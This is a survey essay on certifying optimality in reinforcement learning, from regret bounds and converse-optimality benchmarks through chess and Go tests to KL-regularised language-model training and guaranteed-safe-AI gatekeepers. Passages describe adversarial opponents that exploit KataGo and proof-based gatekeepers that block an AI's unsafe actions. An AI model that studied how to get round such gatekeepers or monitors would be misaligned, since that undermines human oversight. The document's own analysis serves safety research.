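*Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) gives an explicit lower bound on regret for tasks that never reset. Regret is the total reward lost over T steps compared with always acting optimally. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, and D the diameter, which is the longest expected time needed to get from one state to another by the fastest route. For any learning algorithm, some problem with diameter at most D causes an expected regret of at least c√(DSAT), where c is between 0.0152 and 0.0291 depending on the size of the problem and on T. The previous explicit value of c was 0.015. With 40 states, 10 actions and a diameter of 64, c is 0.02, so keeping the average loss below 0.001 per step on every such problem takes at least about 10 million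 steps.

These figures assume that the learner can choose its own actions. With a fixed data set, the amount of data needed also depends on coverage. A common measure of coverage is the largest ratio of how often the target policy visits a state and action to how often they occur in the data, and the amount needed grows with this ratio. If a better policy takes some action in 10% of its steps and the data contain it in 0.1%, the ratio is at least 100. If the data never contain the action, the ratio is infinite, and Steier notes that reliable improvement is then impossible without further assumptions.

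Collecting more data does not always help. In *Ask to Learn* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a learner has a fixed data set and can also query a simulator. The learner chooses the state and time of each query, but a fixed policy chooses the action. For example, a model of a physician's decisions might choose the treatment for a simulated patient. If the policy never takes some action in a given state, queries add no information about that action there. The original data then set a "certification limit", a level of accuracy that further queries cannot improve on.

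Zhang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the number of queries needed to find a policy within ε of the optimum. The bound depends on how hard it is to tell competing policies apart, so an unfamiliar state matters only if learning about it could change which policy looks better. Their algorithm chooses queries that help distinguish these policies. In experiments, it needed 3 to 22 times fewer queries than methods that spread them evenly or sent them where data were scarce.

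Even full coverage of states and actions is not enough to certify optimality if the data lack the true reward. Wang considers two versions of a task that produce identical observations but have success and failure reversed, so a policy that always succeeds in one always fails in the other. A learner that never checks the outcome cannot tell which version it is in. If the best policy in each version always succeeds, any policy the learner chooses has an optimality gap of at least ½ in one of them.

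## How close do trained agents come where the optimum is known?

To measure an agent's optimality gap directly, researchers need to know V*. Few control problems have explicit solutions, so researchers either build a problem around a solution chosen in advance or use games that a computer has solved completely.

### Building a problem around its solution

In converse optimality, the designer first chooses a value function and a policy, then constructs a system and a reward for which the chosen value function and policy satisfy the verification condition.

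The construction is simplest for a control-affine system, one in which the action enters the motion linearly. Without noise and with one state variable,

dX = (m(X) + g(X)a) dt.

The designer picks the desired value function w, the function g and a further function h, and then sets

m = −¼g²w′ − h, with reward w′h − a² per unit of time.

Over an infinite horizon without discounting, the HJB equation requires the supremum over a of the reward plus w′·(m + ga) to be zero. The terms in h cancel, and completing the square gives

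−a² + gw′a − ¼g²w′² = −(a − ½gw′)².

This is never positive, and it is zero exactly when a = ½gw′. So w solves the equation, the proposed policy is a = ½gw′, and any other action falls short by the square of its distance from ½gw′.

If w = −x², g = 1 and h = x³, the system is dX = (½X − X³ + a) dt with reward −2X⁴ − a². With a = 0, the state moves away from zero and settles near 0.71 or −0.71. The best action is a = −X, and the best total reward from x = 1 is −1. The evaluator knows this solution, but the learner sees only the states and rewards.

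The square alone does not prove optimality. With h = 0, the same recipe gives dX = (½X + a) dt and reward −a². The function −x² still solves the HJB equation, but doing nothing earns 0, which is better. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) excludes this leftover-value failure in continuous time by requiring a penalty in every state except the origin.

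*Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality* (Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to discounted discrete-time problems with random noise. It uses a quadratic value function, for which the noise only subtracts a constant. With several state variables, the designer can also insert a rotation that varies with the state, which makes the motion nonlinear without changing the value function. The theorem's conditions allow the penalty on the state to be zero, so they do not exclude the discrete-time version of the h = 0 example. Requiring a positive penalty in every direction would exclude it.

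For these smooth tasks, an algebraic proof shows that the Bellman equation holds at every state and action. A program then tests each generated task on a declared grid of states, checking that the Bellman residual at the proposed action is below a tolerance and that the best action is unique. It also simulates the proposed policy to check that the state stays bounded. These checks can catch coding errors, but they do not cover states off the grid, where the guarantee comes from the algebra.

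### The measured gaps

Both papers compare five standard algorithms (A2C, DDPG, PPO, SAC and TD3). PPO and A2C learn only from fresh experience, while the other three store and reuse past experience. The tasks are a robot arm with several joints, a vehicle whose controls act with a delay, a simplified quadrotor, and a system with two state variables whose value function has a kink. The table gives the mean gap divided by the size of the optimal value, so 0 is optimal and 1 means the penalties were twice as large as necessary.

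| Task | Smallest mean gap | Largest mean gap |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, varied starting states | 58.5 (TD3) | 2,360 (A2C) |
| Arm, one repeated starting state | 64.6 (PPO) | 1,530 (TD3) |
| Vehicle | 15.8 (PPO) | 14,600 (DDPG) |
| Quadrotor | 0.59 (PPO) | 2.18 (DDPG) |
| Kinked value function | 1.05 (SAC) | 12.97 (A2C) |

PPO's penalties on the vehicle task were almost 17 times the smallest possible, so Ouerdane and colleagues' description of it as near the certified optimum is true only in comparison with the other four algorithms. An ordinary benchmark would have ranked PPO first without showing how far it was from the optimum.

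The 95% confidence intervals are also wide, running from 4.6 to 30.7 for PPO on the vehicle and from 3,370 to 31,300 for DDPG. The comparison may be uneven, because Ibrahim and colleagues state that all algorithms had matched training budgets but later say that PPO and A2C had substantially more interaction with the vehicle. On the kinked tasks, each algorithm had only 30,000 training steps, a deliberately low limit. The figures therefore describe particular training runs, and longer training might reduce them.

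TD3 had the smallest gap on the arm when the starting states varied and the largest when every run began from the same state. Ibrahim and colleagues think this is because varied starts give TD3 more diverse experience to reuse, but they did not test this explanation separately.

Two versions of the same algorithm can differ in how reliably they approach the optimum. Ouerdane and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that trained PPO on 160 unstable systems with known solutions, using one standard method of adjusting the network's weights for half of the systems and another for the rest. The variance of the relative loss differed between the halves by a factor of 2.6, far more than chance would explain.

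Both papers also report a "regret", defined as the difference in immediate reward between the optimal action and the agent's action, summed over the run. As written, the formula evaluates both actions in the same state, so the penalty for being in that state cancels and only the difference in effort remains. An agent that does nothing would therefore score better than the optimal policy. The shortfall in the gap identity avoids this problem because it includes the value of the next state.

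### Kinks and hidden states

For value functions with kinks, Ouerdane and colleagues replace the HJB equation with inequalities on generalised slopes. In one of their tasks, with state (x, y), the supposed value function is

w = −(x² + 2xy + 2y²) for x ≥ 0, and w = −(2x² − 2xy + 2y²) for x < 0.

This function has a ridge where x = 0 and y > 0. The proposed policy pushes the state towards the ridge from both sides, so the state slides along it towards the origin. According to w, the total reward from a point on the ridge is −2y². But during the slide, y shrinks at the rate 8y and the agent receives reward at the rate −40y², so the actual total from the same point is −2.5y². No other policy attains −2y² either, because both staying on the ridge and leaving it produce a positive shortfall.

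The error is the same as in the sawtooth solutions of the exit problem. At the ridge, the paper's certificate requires the supremum in the HJB equation to be zero for one selected slope and at most zero for the others. A viscosity subsolution needs the supremum to be at least zero for all of them. Like the sawteeth, w is only an upper bound.

The numerical checks missed the problem because they simulate the proposed policy only to confirm that the state stays bounded. Comparing its total reward with w would have revealed the discrepancy. Measured against w, the supposedly optimal policy would itself have a gap of 0.25 on the ridge. This is small compared with most of the gaps in the table, but it makes the reported gaps for the kinked tasks somewhat too large. The results for these tasks are also uncertain because one of the five configurations fails even the paper's own inequality, and the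 text excludes it from the certified results while the caption of the results table includes it.

When an agent cannot observe the full state, it should be compared with the best policy that has the same observations. Suppose the best policy with full information scores −10, the best policy with a noisy sensor scores −13, and a trained agent with the same sensor scores −14. The agent's optimality gap is 1, and the remaining difference of 3 is the loss caused by the noisy sensor. Ouerdane and colleagues construct tasks around an "information state", a summary of past observations that contains everything relevant to future decisions, so the certified policy uses only information available to the learner. They also give a formula for the loss caused by the sensor in linear systems with quadratic penalties and normally distributed noise. All their experiments with trained agents use fully observed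 tasks.

### Chess endgames

Chess endgames provide a test that was not designed around a convenient formula. Public endgame tablebases list the result under perfect play for positions with up to seven pieces, along with the moves that preserve that result.

In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) used endgame tablebases to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. Its neural network learned from games the program played against itself. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses these outputs to examine possible continuations. In the endings they studied, they tested every three- and four-piece position in which the choice of move could affect the result. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so a move that only delayed a win counted as correct.

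| Version | Mistakes in 54,031 three-piece positions | Error rate in 20.6 million four-piece positions |
|---|---|---|
| Early network alone | 568 | 10.0% |
| Early network with search | 13 | 0.83% |
| Strong network alone | 5 | 0.23% |
| Strong network with search | 0 | 0.0035% |

With a search of 400 simulated continuations per move, the strong network made 714 mistakes in the four-piece positions, or about one in 29,000. The chess test ignores how long a win takes, so its measure is not comparable with the one used in the constructed control tasks, where no agent came nearly as close to the optimum.

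Mistakes are more common in drawn positions. Only 3.4% of the tested positions with a queen against a rook are draws. Without search, the strong network erred in about 2% of those draws, compared with 0.25% of all positions in that ending. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) reports a similar pattern for a later version of Leela, whose network erred in 4.6% of the draws and 0.8% of the wins. Haque and colleagues also grouped positions by the number of moves to a forced mate, and found that the network playing without search had higher error rates in groups with fewer positions.

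This fits the idea that a network is less accurate in states that were rare in training. But the evidence is indirect because the number of positions that exist is only a rough guide to how often they occurred in training. Haque and colleagues leave counting the training positions to future work.

Search corrected every mistake in positions close to a forced mate, and the remaining errors were in positions further from mate. Adding simulations does not steadily improve every decision, however. In one position, the network alone preferred the winning move, but search with up to 1,600 simulations chose a move that only draws, returning to the winning move after about 2,700. In another, the network alone was wrong, and so was the search until about 12,000 simulations.

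Outside the tablebases, researchers can still test agents on positions with a proven forced win. *Impartial Games* (2022) reports that Leela missed the winning sequence in a position from a real game against Stockfish, another leading chess program, even after examining more than a million positions. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle in which Leela did not find the forced checkmate after examining 60 million positions, 92.5% of which followed from a single first move.

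### Does beating every opponent imply optimal play?

An optimal policy in a two-player game guarantees at least a certain result against every possible opponent, but a tournament tests a policy against only a few. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish without losing one. Haque and colleagues note that Leela had surpassed AlphaZero's published strength by 2020. *Diversifying AI* (2023) points out that the top chess programs still get stronger each competition season, so it is uncertain whether any of them is near optimal play.

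An agent that plays optimally against a perfect opponent can still have wrong value estimates. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) tested AlphaZero agents against a perfect opponent in a game where optimal play by both sides leads to a tie. The agents learned to play optimally in these matches, but in some positions their networks chose the winning move while predicting a loss. A value estimate with such errors could not serve as the candidate in a verification argument. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports that the agents played much worse when they used the network without search.

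*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) trained agents of this type on Connect Four and Chomp, a game in which players take turns removing squares from a grid. The agents became strong but did not routinely reach perfect play, even in these small games. Additional training signals made their moves match the exact solution much more often, especially in Chomp.

Go is the clearest counterexample. Under rules that exclude draws, one colour wins with perfect play, so an optimal player would win every game with that colour. Go programs already played far better than the best humans when Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program. These opponents won more than 97% of games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. They were not strong players in general, but they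 led KataGo into serious blunders. Other superhuman Go programs had the same weakness, and human experts could learn to exploit it without a computer's help.

One such opponent refutes optimality, which no number of wins over ordinary opponents could prove. KataGo's earlier record was good evidence about its play in positions that strong players reach. Its new opponents steered the game into positions that strong players seldom reach, and an optimal policy would have to handle those too.

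Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and none withstood newly trained opponents:

- KataGo's developers had added positions of the kind it was losing to its training games. The retrained program never lost to the original opponent. But a new opponent won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo examined 512 continuations per move, well above the 64 at which Tseng and colleagues consider it superhuman. Another won 56% against the May 2024 version at 65,536 continuations.
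- Nine rounds of alternately training KataGo and its opponent produced a version that usually beat every earlier opponent. A new one won 81% of games at 512 continuations, after training with less than 5% of the computation spent on the defended program. The final opponent from the nine rounds still won 42% at 65,536.
- A Go program built on a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, had the same weakness.

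The third result suggests that the type of network is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because playing only against copies of itself gives a program little incentive to explore positions that those copies avoid. Adding the missing positions to the training data only partly helped. Human players find the positions that defeated the program after the nine rounds only slightly different from the earlier ones and about equally easy to defend.

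## Can a language model's training objective be checked in the same way?

A language model is a neural network that gives a probability to every next token (a word or part of a word), based on the text so far. Developers train it to predict text, then usually train it further by reinforcement learning. If each task requires a single answer and the objective includes a particular penalty, the best policy has an explicit formula that can be verified in a few lines of algebra.

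### The optimum for single answers

Fix one question. Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, r(y) the reward for that answer, and ref(y) its probability under a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y)r(y) − b·D(π‖ref), where D(π‖ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/ref(y)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two models agree and grows as they move apart. The number b > 0 (unrelated to the drift in earlier sections) sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, explain that maximising the reward alone can lead to degenerate text and to a model that repeats the same few answers.

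The candidate is

π*(y) = ref(y)·exp(r(y)/b)/Z, with Z = Σ ref(y)·exp(r(y)/b).

Solving this for the reward gives r(y) = b log Z + b log(π*(y)/ref(y)). When we substitute that into J, the reference cancels:

J(π) = b log Z − b·D(π‖π*).

Since log u ≤ u − 1, the sum Σ π log(π*/π) is at most Σ (π* − π), which is at most zero. The divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if π = π*. So no policy's objective value exceeds b log Z, and π* attains this bound. These are the two halves of a verification theorem, with b log Z as the value function. The optimality gap of any other policy is b times its divergence from π*. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) and *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) both use this identity.

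It also gives a test that does not require Z. Define

c(y) = r(y) − b log(π(y)/ref(y)) = b log Z + b log(π*(y)/π(y)).

If c has the same value for every answer the reference model can give, then π*/π is constant. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the constant is 1 and π is optimal. Conversely, if π = π*, then c is constant. Tang and colleagues call this property generation consistency, and they train models by reducing the variance of c across sampled answers.

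Here is an example with three possible answers and b = 1:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Optimal probability | c before training | c at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.62 |

The untrained model earns 0.5 and the optimum earns 0.62. The gap of 0.12 equals the untrained model's divergence from π*.

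If we now raise the reward for B to 5, the best policy that never gives B answers A 87% of the time and C 13% of the time. The value of c is 0.44 for both answers, so the policy passes the test however many of its own answers we sample. It earns 0.44, while the true optimum gives B 97% of the time and earns 3.83.

Tang and colleagues exclude this case by considering only policies that can give every answer the reference can give. A neural network normally meets that condition because it gives every token a positive probability, but that probability may be tiny. If the model gives B once in a million answers, there is a 99% chance that none of 10,000 samples will be B. A single sample of B would expose the problem, since c would be 17.6 there. Testing on the reference model's answers would work in this example because 30% of them are B, but not if the reference model almost never gave the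 better answer.

### How far are trained models from this optimum?

Computing the gap requires Z, a sum over all possible answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 possible answers of 1,000 tokens. Zhao and colleagues needed a similar sum, the total probability of offensive outputs, and could calculate it exactly only for a small model answering one prompt with at most two tokens. That calculation took about 50,000 evaluations.

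Tang and colleagues measured the divergence from π* in a tabular problem, where the program stores a separate probability for each answer. When the training data came from the reference model, their method converged to π*, but a standard policy-gradient method with the same penalty did not. For full-sized models, they reported scores on mathematics problems instead.

For full-sized models, the evidence is indirect. Since b log Z is the same for every policy, a model that scores 0.03 higher on J has a gap 0.03 smaller. Comparing J scores therefore ranks trained models but does not show how far the best of them is from the optimum.

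Several papers estimate Z, but their estimates tend to understate the gap, which is the wrong direction for a certificate. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* uses a second model q to bound log Z from below. By the identity above, b times this bound is q's own score, which is not an upper limit on the scores of other policies. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) averages exp(r/b) over N answers from the reference model. This estimate of Z is correct on average, but its logarithm is too low on average, by an amount proportional to 1/N for large N.

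*Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) describes a cruder shortcut used in practice, which replaces the term containing log Z with the average reward. When B is worth 5, the reference model's average reward is 2, while b log Z is 3.83. Training a network to predict log Z has not worked well either. *GFlowRL* (2026) reports that replacing such a network's output with random noise changed the trained model's average accuracy from 35.61% to 36.19%.

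The problem is much easier if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If the reference model is correct with probability p, then Z = 1 − p + p·exp(1/b), so p is the only unknown. Suppose b = 0.04 and p is one in a million. The best score is then 0.45, because π* is almost always correct but incurs a penalty of 0.55. A sample of 10,000 reference answers would probably contain no correct one, so the naive estimate of the best score would be zero. But if all 10,000 answers are wrong, we can conclude with 95% confidence that p is at most 0.0003, and therefore that the best score is at most 0.68.

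With b = 0.001, the best score is 0.986 even for this p, so the upper bound of 1 is nearly exact. A model that is correct 95% of the time and has a divergence of 20 from the reference scores 0.93, which is at most 0.07 below the best score. Its accuracy and divergence can both be estimated by sampling its own answers. When answers are checked and the penalty is weak, certifying that a model is near-optimal on a given set of questions therefore mostly requires counting its mistakes.

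Such a certificate provides little information about which correct answers the model gives, because a model can behave quite differently from π* and still be almost optimal. The formula for π* preserves the relative probabilities of answers with equal rewards. If the reference model gives two correct solutions in the ratio 60 to 40, so does π*. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) cites studies in which trained models produced less diverse answers, which is evidence that they depart from π*. But if training shifts the ratio to 99 to 1, the divergence increases by only 0.46, which lowers the objective by 0.018 with b = 0.04 and by less than 0.0005 with b = 0.001.

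*A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) expresses the divergence through success rates alone. In the first example, success rates of 0.5 and 0.73 give the correct value of 0.12. But this expression assumes that both models follow the exponential formula with different values of b, which is not true of a model that has lost diversity among its correct answers.

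Rare failures are equally hard to see in the objective. If a harmful answer lowers the reward by 1 and has a probability of one in a million, it lowers the expected reward by only one millionth, yet a billion queries would produce about a thousand such answers. Zhao and colleagues found that standard training quickly made offensive outputs less likely but then made little progress, because the model rarely sampled them. Their method searches for such outputs. In the two-token experiment, it made them much less likely than standard training did, with almost the same average reward.

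### What current training does instead

Much current training rewards answers that a program can check. *CLIPO* (2026) gives unit tests for code and equivalence checkers for mathematics as examples. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes. The model produces a group of answers to each question. The algorithm scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

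GRPO also clips its updates. With a typical limit of 20%, raising the probability of an answer with a positive score stops improving the objective once that probability is 20% higher than when the model produced the answer. Clipping keeps each update small, but the formula for π* does not include it.

If all answers in a group earn the same reward, every score is zero and the group affects the policy only through the penalty, if there is one. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, 99.2% of groups of eight contain no success, so training rarely receives any signal. Without a penalty, c(y) is the reward, and a model that always fails passes the consistency test on its own answers.

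*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) derives the policies at which GRPO training would stop changing the model. Under such a policy, the expected normalised score of any answer the model still gives must be within b of the average. This condition differs from the exponential formula, so even fully converged GRPO training would not in general reach π*.

The penalty varies between projects. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) trained a model for science and mathematics questions without a penalty, because its two graphics processors did not have enough memory to hold a reference model as well. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that the reference may be a fixed earlier model or the current one. In that paper's experiments with rewards only at the end of a task, GRPO without a penalty collapsed, and its errors increased during training.

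A moving reference also weakens the penalty for moving away from the original model. If each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference and reaches the exact optimum, the result after k rounds is proportional to ref(y)·exp(k·r(y)/b), where ref is the original model. After 100 rounds, the effective penalty coefficient is b/100. Real updates are also noisy, and *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) argues that the accumulated variance degrades the target distribution.

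Developers don't always want the exact optimum. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that diversity keeps falling without a penalty, and that a penalty preserves diversity but lowers accuracy on the training tasks. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers closely monitor a model's divergence from the reference, partly because a very large value can indicate a bug. Before training, this divergence is always zero, but the divergence from π* need not be, and in the first example it is 0.12.

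### An agent that acts over many steps

Suppose a language model has up to 200 steps to repair a program. It can read files, run commands, search the web and ask the user questions. It receives a reward of 1 if the program passes a set of tests at the end and 0 otherwise. Each hypothesis of the verification theorem is harder to meet in this setting.

When a model writes a single answer, the dynamics are known exactly, since each action adds a token to the text. When an agent interacts with the outside world, its next input may come from a program, a website or a person. In a sealed computing environment, one can save the complete state and try different actions from it, so the environment serves as an exact simulator. One cannot save and restore a person's state in this way, and a model of the person's replies will contain errors.

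Suppose these errors change the model's probability for any event at the next step by at most η. Over H steps, the chance that the model and reality diverge is at most Hη. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, every policy's value in the model is therefore within Hη of its value in reality. The certified policy's value may be up to Hη lower in reality, and the best attainable value up to Hη higher, so a certified gap of g in the model can grow to g + 2Hη. With 200 steps, η = 0.001 and g = 0.01, the bound on the gap is 0.41. To keep it at 0.05, η must be at most 0.0001, including after actions that nobody has tried.

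Defining the state causes a different problem. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) notes that the model's input usually serves as the state, but an agent's input does not include unopened files or what the user actually wants. Taking the full record of actions and observations as the state fixes this formally, but the number of possible records grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten actions and ten possible observations per step, there are 10^400 possible records after 200 steps.

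Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that there is probably no general way around this difficulty. For partially observed problems with finitely many states and a horizon no longer than the number of states, they showed that deciding whether some policy earns at least a given reward is PSPACE-complete. This makes it as hard as any problem a computer can solve with unlimited time and memory polynomial in the problem's size. Short, easily checked certificates therefore cannot exist for all such problems unless the complexity classes NP and PSPACE are equal, which most theorists doubt. With no fixed horizon and no discounting, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some policy reaches a goal with more than a given probability. These are worst-case results, and some partially observed problems, such as linear systems with quadratic penalties and normally distributed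 noise, have exact solutions.

There are two obvious ways to define the class of competing policies, but neither works well. If the class includes every rule for choosing actions, it includes one that types the correct repair immediately, however hard that repair is to find. If it includes only the policies that a network of a given size can represent, the Bellman inequality still gives an upper bound, but perhaps no network in the class attains it. For example, a network may be so small that it must give the same answer to two questions with different correct answers. Choosing the best action for each question separately gives a bound of 1, while the best such network earns 0.5.

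A value function for this task cannot feasibly be computed exactly, and formal bounds on neural networks' errors have so far covered only small control problems. However, the gap between the agent's performance and the best possible can be bounded from above without a model, because the reward never exceeds 1. If the agent succeeds in 95% of a large random sample of tasks, its gap on such tasks is about 0.05 at most. If it succeeds in 40%, the bound doesn't show whether the agent is poor or the tasks are impossible with the available information.

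Even that simple certificate is valid only if future tasks and environments resemble the sample. In open use, websites are redesigned, users learn what the agent does, and attackers look for inputs that mislead it. Attackers' record against KataGo shows how much this can matter. A certificate could cover a set of possible environments, but checking a policy's worst-case loss over a set of models is NP-hard even for ordinary decision processes.

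Two of the five hypotheses, known dynamics and a fixed environment, can hold in a sealed environment but fail once people or the open internet are involved. The state and the class of competitors can be defined, but the state space is then enormous or the bound is loose. The value function can only be bounded, and the bound is useful mainly where the agent already succeeds almost every time.

### Guaranteed safe AI

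One response to these difficulties is to prove something weaker than optimality. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees. The approach has three parts: a world model that describes the system's effects, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

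Such a proof can use a method from earlier sections. Let w be a nonnegative function of the state that is at least 1 in every harmful state and does not rise on average under any permitted action. Then the probability of ever reaching a harmful state from state x is at most w(x). This follows from the same argument as the first half of the verification theorem, with harm in place of reward. A separate program, called a gatekeeper, can enforce the condition by blocking every action that would make w rise on average. The bound then holds for any policy behind the gatekeeper, however its developers trained it, and nobody needs to know the best attainable reward.

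The main funder of this work is the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), through its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains why it cancelled a planned track to develop specialised AI systems. General models were improving so fast that Dalrymple expected many of the required capabilities to arrive without the programme's help. Nora Ammann, who has since become director, sets out a revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). The plan moves the £18 million set aside for that track into tools for modelling and proof, and says that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers has become less likely. The first applications will be in cybersecurity, and the programme is due to end in 2027.

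Critics doubt that anyone can build the world models. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* addresses the two critiques considered the most substantial, an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds. Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world, whose rules and initial conditions aren't known precisely enough. For example, proving that a DNA synthesis machine can't produce anything harmful would require predicting what a new virus does to a human body. Someone would also have to check that the actual machine matches the one in the proof. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says such proposals would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Hatfield-Dodds welcomes formally verified software but does not regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

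Ammann answers that a world model can be inexact as long as it is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything that can really happen. For example, a model that bounds a temperature below 50 degrees can support a proof that the temperature never reaches 60, without predicting its actual value. Agustin Martinez Suñe points out in a reply to Dickson that the specification can set a limit on the probability of harm, so the approach does not promise that nothing will go wrong.

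Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, answers the DNA example in a comment on Ammann's post. The machine would refuse any sequence not on a list approved by a biosafety board, so it would not have to predict which sequences are dangerous. This makes the proof feasible, but safety then depends on the board's judgement.

Another commenter raises the strongest objection, asking how one would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. The only model that is certainly sound may be one in which a user could do anything after reading a message. Under that model, every message might lead to harm, so a gatekeeper would have to block them all. No proposal in this exchange solves that problem. The approach is much more promising where the relevant behaviour is mostly digital, as with the verified firewall that Dalrymple suggests as a first demonstration. ARIA's move to cybersecurity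 fits this assessment, although ARIA attributes the move to the speed of AI progress.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that monitoring a system while it runs would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. But the guarantee holds only if the world model is right, and monitoring can detect observations that the model rules out. The system can then shut down or switch to a trusted backup.

### Undecidability

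Other critics argue that verification is impossible in principle. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply Rice's theorem, under which no program can decide, for every program, whether its outputs have a given non-trivial property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) includes the standard proof. Suppose a checker could always tell whether an AI system answers acceptably, and that never answering counts as unacceptable. For any program P, we could build a system that first runs P and, if P stops, answers acceptably. This system is acceptable if and only if P stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

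This rules out a checker that gives the correct verdict on every possible system, but it does not prevent someone from proving that a particular system is acceptable. A verification theorem likewise certifies only the candidates that meet its conditions and leaves the others undecided. Omohundro responds to the critics by arguing that engineers should design systems so that proofs about them are possible. Melo and colleagues similarly want safety to follow from a system's architecture, which must also guarantee that the system stops. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, goes further and argues that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether a machine's traits are decidable.

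The theorem does not apply to a language model with fixed weights and limits on the length of its input and output. Such a model always stops and has finitely many possible inputs, so a program could in principle check every one, but there are far too many to check in practice. The main drawback of the reply is that a developer who deploys only systems with proofs must give up any system for which nobody has found a proof, and at present these include general-purpose language model agents.

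### Proofs written by AI

With AI systems, formal proofs take far less work to produce. *Lean* (De Moura, 2026) describes how a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into the programming language and proof assistant Lean, then proved the translated code correct for every possible input. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can formally verify their own papers. AI-written proofs can be very long. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and checking it took a machine with 96 processor cores.

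Such tools could help with verification theorems. A proof assistant would have rejected the invalid steps in the twice-corrected proof for viscosity solutions.

Lean would not have checked whether the theorem was the right one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret formal proofs, gives an example. A natural way to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is to state that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number. Lean still accepts it as a statement, though no proof of it could succeed.

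Larger statements are much harder to read. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, 290 of which came with Lean code. According to a Xena post, about 38 of these code files do not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said they did. In another project, an AI system formally proved the classification of finite simple groups. Understanding what it proved requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the most intricate ones.

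The post argues that the proof itself is the best evidence that those definitions are correct. A mistake in defining one of the groups would probably make the classification false, and a false statement has no proof. Safety specifications lack this protection, because if someone forgets to list a type of harm, the theorem remains true and becomes easier to prove. Ammann therefore expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, and the ARIA programme is funding tools to help people examine them.

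Claims of optimality can go wrong in the same way. In the earlier counterexample, the definition of an admissible policy was narrowed to exclude doing nothing. Under that definition, Lean would accept a proof that −x² is the value function. An AI system searching for any provable version of a claim might well arrive at such a definition, and a person would have to notice that the definition excludes the best policy.

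## Does an optimal policy show that the agent pursues its stated objective?

Suppose that a trained policy has a valid certificate. The model is accurate, the definition of an admissible policy leaves nothing out, and the optimality gap is zero. One might conclude that the agent is pursuing its training reward, or even that it is pursuing what its designers wanted. But these are separate claims:

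1. The policy is optimal in the situations that occurred in training.
2. The policy is optimal in every situation that the problem allows.
3. The agent has the stated objective as its goal.
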